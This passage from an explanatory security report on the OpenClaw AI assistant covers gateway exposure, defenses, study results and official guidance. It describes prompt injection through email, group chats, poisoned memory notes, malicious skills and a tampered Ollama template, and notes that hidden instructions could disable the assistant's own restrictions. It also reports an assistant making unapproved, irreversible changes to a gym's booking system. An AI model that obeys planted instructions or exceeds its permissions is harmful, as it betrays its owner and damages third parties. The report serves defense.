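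Eykholt and colleagues also note that, outside a sandbox, the assistant can change OpenClaw's own settings and code, so a hidden instruction could in theory turn off the restrictions meant to contain the assistant. They attribute this to the assistant's power to act as the user, not to a programming mistake. This is consistent with the developers' view that it is not an ordinary bug, but it weakens their advice to rely on limits around the model, because the model can reach some of those limits by default.

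Microsoft handled EchoLeak differently. The attack received a CVE number and a patch even though it relied on prompt injection. Microsoft could not make the model immune either, but it controlled the whole product and could change how data moved through it. OpenClaw's developers have less control because each owner chooses the model, accounts and tools. But they set the defaults, and could require approval before the agent sends data to a new recipient, as Meta's rule suggests for an agent that also handles private data and untrusted input.

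The classification affects owners mainly through updates. They can fix a flaw like CVE-2026-25253 by installing a new version. When the developers close a report as injection alone, they issue no advisory or patch, so an owner can run the latest version with no outstanding advisories and still have an assistant that a stranger can control by email.

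## Reducing reach, permissions and damage

An owner can limit who reaches the gateway, what the assistant may do, and how much an attacker gains if those limits fail, but can't make the model immune to hidden instructions. Most of these measures are free, but they take time to set up and make the assistant somewhat less convenient to use.

### Reach

If the owner leaves the gateway on loopback, strangers can't connect to it, so they can't guess the token or exploit a flaw in the login. The owner can still reach it remotely through an SSH tunnel, but has to start the tunnel before each use, which is easy on a laptop and awkward on a phone. Chat apps work without the tunnel.

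Tailscale Serve offers similar protection with less daily effort, once the owner has installed Tailscale on every device. The control panel accepts the owner's Tailscale identity instead of a token, but programs that use the gateway's HTTP endpoints still need the usual secret. Login without a token is safe only if the gateway's machine is trustworthy, so OpenClaw advises owners to turn it off if untrusted code may run there.

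Both methods leave the owner open to attacks that don't need an outside connection to the gateway. ClawJacked and the link that stole the token both reached loopback gateways through the owner's browser, and a hidden instruction can arrive by email.

An organization whose staff share a panel can use the gateway's trusted proxy mode, in which each person logs in separately through a proxy. The organization can then remove one person without changing everyone's token. The proxy must be the only network path to the gateway and must overwrite any identity headers that visitors send. A private owner using this mode would have to maintain a domain, a certificate and a login system, and a mistake could let strangers in, as the January proxy error did.

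A gateway that listens beyond loopback also needs a firewall that admits only a short list of addresses. The list can lock the owner out when a home or phone connection changes its address. Firewall rules for Docker can fail without an error message, so OpenClaw tells owners to scan the server from outside after setting them. On most servers, the scan should find only the SSH port and the proxy's ports open.

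Updates fix known flaws, some of which undo the other measures. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national cybersecurity authority, warned of one that could give a stranger operator access without device pairing. It also warned of a way around the sandbox, which the developers fixed in version 2026.3.31. Keeping up takes effort, since OpenClaw released a new version about every two days before August. An update can also loosen settings the owner has left at their defaults, as the April releases did, so the settings are worth checking afterwards.

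### Permissions

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging-only tool profile | Shell commands and changes to files | Messages to the wrong people, including leaks from the conversation | Most practical tasks |
| Approval for commands | Unlisted commands, including the model's honest mistakes | Harm through other tools, and prompts the owner approves without reading | Interruptions and stalled night jobs |
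| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside it | Misuse of connected accounts and shared folders | Installing Docker and choosing folders |
| Separate machine and accounts | Theft of the owner's own files and logins | Misuse of the assistant's accounts, such as spam | A second computer or server, and forwarding the assistant what it needs |

OpenClaw also has a setting that limits the message tool to the current conversation or service, which would stop an instruction in a group chat from making the assistant send text to a stranger on another app.

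Several studies from 2026 measured how often attacks succeed with and without a defense:

- In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, researchers added a written warning to the prompt of a very small open-weight model.
- In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), they put security rules in the system prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and exposed it to malicious skills.
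- In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), they ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with each of six models, then added a layer that holds suspicious commands for a person's approval.
- In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), they tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a permission policy.
- Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a rented server with working test accounts and planted 169 attacks in chats, emails, files and web pages. Their defense combined a filter for suspicious text with fixed rules that allow a tool call, block it or refer it to a person.
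- In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), they connected OpenClaw to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, then tried to plant false notes in its memory and malicious skills on its machine.

| Defense | Study | Successful attacks without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* | 36.0% | 23.0% |
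| Approval of suspicious commands, six models together | *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| Tool-permission policy, Slack tasks | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | 58% | 10.8% |
| Text filter and tool-call rules | Zhao and colleagues | 27.2% | 0% |
| Safety checklist, against malicious skills | *Your Agent, Their Asset* | 88.5% | 63.8% |
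| Waiting for approval before changing memory files | *Your Agent, Their Asset* | 87.0% | 5.0% |

The attacks differ from study to study, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Written security rules did not lower task completion (83% with them, 80% without), but almost two-thirds of the attacks still worked. The small model's warning had no detectable effect.

The approval layer stopped only 18 of the 156 attacks that got past the models. It compared commands with 35 known dangerous patterns, so it missed some encoded commands and attacks split into harmless-looking steps. OpenClaw's ask mode instead prompts for everything that is not on a list of allowed commands, so this result is weak evidence about how well that mode works. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83.0% of the attacks with no extra layer, while DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 19.1% with one.

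Zhao and colleagues' defense got the best result and interfered with only nine of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they wrote seven of its rules for the wallet, firewall settings and mailbox that their own attacks targeted, and they tested it with one model. It might miss an attack on something the rules don't cover. They also found that all 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models, because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the same role as the owner's. An owner can avoid this by allowing only trusted people to address the assistant in a group.

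With Progent, the agent completed 20.8% of its Slack tasks under attack, compared with 47.5% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls, which the owner would pay for. An attack designed to get around the policy did no better than the standard one, but the researchers tried only one simple design against a weak model.

Asking the assistant to get approval before changing its memory files stopped most planted notes. It also stopped about 94% of legitimate updates, so an owner would have to approve nearly every new preference the assistant recorded. The checklist worked fairly well against planted notes but poorly against malicious skills, because a skill's script can run without the model ever reading it. Checking skills before installation is unreliable too. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study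 of 67,453 submissions to the ClawHub marketplace, in which fewer than 1% of the skills flagged by any of three scanners were flagged by all three.

### Damage

Limits on outbound connections can stop an assistant from sending stolen files to an attacker's server. The owner allows a list of destinations and blocks the rest, usually with a proxy that all traffic must pass through. Data can still leave through a permitted service, such as the owner's email account. The list also has to be short to be useful, which doesn't suit an assistant that browses the web.

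Giving credentials narrow permissions and short lifetimes limits what a thief can do with them and for how long. A read-only token for a code repository, for example, can't alter the code. An intruder who still controls the gateway can use whatever credential it currently holds, so short lifetimes mainly help against credentials copied for use elsewhere. Companies can issue short-lived tokens automatically from a central vault. A private owner can get part of the benefit by setting an expiry date when creating a token.

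Without logs, an owner can't find out which accounts an intruder used. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends moving OpenClaw's logs out of the default /tmp directory, which many systems clear on restart. Keeping a copy on another machine is safer still, though it means storing private text in one more place.

After an exposure, the owner should close the gateway to outsiders before replacing any keys, because an intruder who is still inside could read the new ones. The owner should then set a new gateway token, update the devices that use it, confirm that the old token fails, and then revoke the credentials of every connected service. Each service has its own page for this, so an owner with ten connections may need an evening.

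An intruder may also have left instructions in the assistant's memory. Microsoft suggests backing up only the workspace folder, because a copy of the whole ~/.openclaw directory includes the credentials. That folder also holds the memory notes, so restoring a workspace backup made after the break-in could bring back a planted instruction.

### The exposure runbook and the security audit

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* is a checklist for owners who want to use the gateway remotely. It lists five access patterns: an SSH tunnel, Tailscale Serve, a private network, an identity-checking proxy and the public internet. OpenClaw advises choosing the narrowest pattern that works and describes public exposure as rare and high-risk.

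Before changing anything, the owner writes down the bind mode, the login method, who can message each agent, and which tools and outside accounts each agent has. The owner then runs the built-in audit with the command "openclaw security audit", which has a more thorough "deep" option. The audit gives each problem a severity and can fix some of them. It flags missing secrets, settings whose names mark them as dangerous, and warnings the owner has chosen to hide. The owner should resolve critical findings first.

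OpenClaw advises owners to rerun the audit each time they open another kind of access, and then to check that an approved device can connect and an unapproved one can't.

The runbook's minimum baseline for exposed gateways keeps the gateway on loopback with a long random token and gives each person who messages the assistant a separate conversation. It sets the assistant to the messaging profile, blocks shell commands and turns off extra powers for selected senders. Every session except the owner's main conversation runs in a sandbox.

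Suppose a freelance translator runs the assistant on a rented server, connected to Telegram, a mailbox and a folder of invoices. The table shows what the baseline would change, based on what each task needs:

| Everyday task | Under the baseline | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and drafting text in Telegram | Works | |
| Messaging a client through a connected chat app | Works | |
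| Opening the control panel on a laptop | Works through an SSH tunnel | |
| Opening it on a phone | Stops | Tailscale Serve |
| Sorting invoices | Stops | File tools, with only that folder shared |
| Running a backup script at night | Stops | Approval for that one command |
| Looking something up online | Stops | A web search tool |
| Checking new mail overnight | Stops | A mail tool |
| Using most skills | Stops | The tool that reads files |

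The translator would be left with a chatbot that can send messages, much like the assistant that owners complained about in March. Restoring every row would again combine private invoices, strangers' emails and a way to send data out. A safer compromise is to restore the file tools for the main assistant and run a separate gateway for web research under its own user account, without access to the mailbox or invoices. This is close to Meta's Rule of Two, but it means maintaining two assistants and copying results between them.

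The baseline also leaves the main conversation outside the sandbox, so file tools restored there could reach everything the gateway's user account can open. The translator would have to sandbox that conversation as well to confine the tools to the invoices.

### NemoClaw and other packaged versions

Packaged versions spare the owner much of this work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. NemoClaw places the assistant in a sandbox that limits its access to files, networks and other programs. Owners can also run the language model on their own computer with Ollama, so their text doesn't go to a model company.

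That option had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-65105, which Itach and Luz (2026) disclosed on August 25 in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*. To let the assistant reach the model server from inside its container, NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which also opened it to every device on the local network. Ollama has no login, and when it listens beyond loopback, it skips a check that protects it from hostile websites. A web page open in the owner's browser could therefore take control of the model server. The installer displayed the address as localhost, so owners had little reason to suspect a problem.

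An attacker could then change the template that Ollama uses to turn a conversation into text for the model, adding a hidden instruction to every later conversation. OpenClaw could not detect the change. The sandbox would still protect much of the computer, but the assistant would follow the hidden instruction using any code repositories, chat services and other accounts it was allowed to use.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists a severity score of 8.1 for the flaw and no reports of real attacks when it became public. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Dark Reading article, lists version 0.0.35 as the fix for macOS and Linux and describes Windows as still unpatched at that time. Closing the port doesn't undo a changed template, so an affected owner also has to replace the model's files.

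NemoClaw's sandbox is still better than OpenClaw's default of no sandbox, and the flaw affected only owners who ran Ollama. But Nvidia had solved the container problem much as OpenClaw's developers did in their Docker setup, by having a program listen on every network interface, and this time the program had no login.

Hosted variants aren't necessarily safer. Most of those Wang and colleagues tested did worse than OpenClaw itself. Volcano Engine's ArkClaw resisted about 90% of attempts to gain extra privileges or spread to other machines, but failed to stop 76% of attempts to gather information about its surroundings.

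### Official guidance

Belgium responded first. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026), dated February 2, told owners to install the fix for CVE-2026-25253 and cautioned that patching "does not remediate historic compromise". This advice was right, although the warning gave the trigger as malicious content that the assistant opens, when the attack worked through the owner's browser. The centre's April 24 *Warning* (2026) covered three more high-severity flaws.

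Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 19, 2026) describes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and as unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. It advises anyone who wants to try it to use a separate machine or virtual machine, dedicated accounts and data that isn't sensitive, and to expect to rebuild the system regularly. Microsoft sells a competing assistant and many of the security products it recommends, but an owner can follow the core advice without buying any of them.

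Chinese authorities issued several warnings in March. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, criticized OpenClaw's "inherently weak default security configurations". According to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) of March 11, CNCERT's recommendations included strengthening network isolation, handling credentials carefully, checking where plugins come from, and installing patches promptly. Coinlive adds that owners should keep the default management port off the public internet.

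On March 13, a center under the Ministry of Public Security warned that remote access to OpenClaw needed no authentication. This was out of date, because the gateway had required a token or password by default since late January. On March 22, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advised individuals to use a dedicated device, virtual machine or container, avoid running OpenClaw with administrator rights, and keep sensitive personal data out of it (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

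The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security center led the broadest guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide recommends never granting AI agents "broad or unrestricted access" and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A note by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), dates the guide to May 1 and describes its audience as organizations, not private owners.

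The Australian agency repeated its advice in August after an assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. Requiring approval before each booking change might have prevented this, but a sandbox would not have, because the harm happened on someone else's system.

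Singapore's advice is the most practical for a private owner. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (May 28, 2026) recommends using an account with few privileges, using trusted skills, replacing keys regularly, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. It also advises organizations to route outbound traffic through a proxy, test their controls by deliberately trying forbidden actions, and check for themselves whether variants such as NemoClaw meet their needs. The advice about variants was sound, and it came three months before the Ollama flaw became public.

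### Whether exposure fell

Exposure rose while most of these warnings were coming out. Censys's count of panels roughly quadrupled between late January and early April, despite the Belgian, Microsoft and Chinese notices. It had fallen by July, after the joint guidance and Singapore's advisory, but owners losing interest could explain the drop. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice from around March, reports over 340,000 exposed instances. That is about four times Censys's April count and is probably a cumulative total.

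There is little sign of quick patching either. The share of panels with an older name, which almost certainly run an unpatched version, fell in early February. But Hunt.io counted about 15,900 of these panels, and SecurityScorecard later counted over 18,000. Although the companies used different methods, the share more likely fell because of new installations than because of updates.

### Who should do the work

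Microsoft says that with self-hosted software, "you are responsible for the blast radius". That is reasonable to expect of a company with security staff. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise expects users to add protections themselves because OpenClaw has few built in. But Zheng and colleagues argue that a growing share of owners have no technical background and can't follow most of the published advice. They offer a skill that applies secure settings automatically. It would probably help many people, although they would have to install third-party code with the assistant's full access.

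OpenClaw's developers can do more with less effort than individual owners can, because a change to a default reaches every new installation. When they began requiring a token or password in January, they protected owners who had never read a warning. Some further changes would be easy, such as refusing short tokens or publishing the Docker port only on 127.0.0.1, though owners who rely on the public port would then have to set up a tunnel. Turning on a sandbox by default would be harder, and the complaints in March suggest that a messaging-only default would not last.

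Hosting companies are in the best position to deal with panels that are already public. A researcher who finds a panel usually sees only its address, but the host knows which customer rents that address and can email them. DigitalOcean, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent had about 74% of the addresses in Hunt.io's sample, so notices from these three companies could have reached most of the owners. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* is a help page with a general warning, so it helps only customers who find it. Other network operators can do something similar. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* gave users steps to check whether port 18789 was open on the campus network.

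Hosts could also block port 18789 until a customer asks to open it. This would miss roughly half of panels, which use other ports, and would inconvenience some customers who had already secured their panels. It also wouldn't stop hidden instructions, which reach the assistant through connections the gateway itself opens. The project can set safer defaults to address hidden instructions, but the owner still has to decide which accounts to connect.
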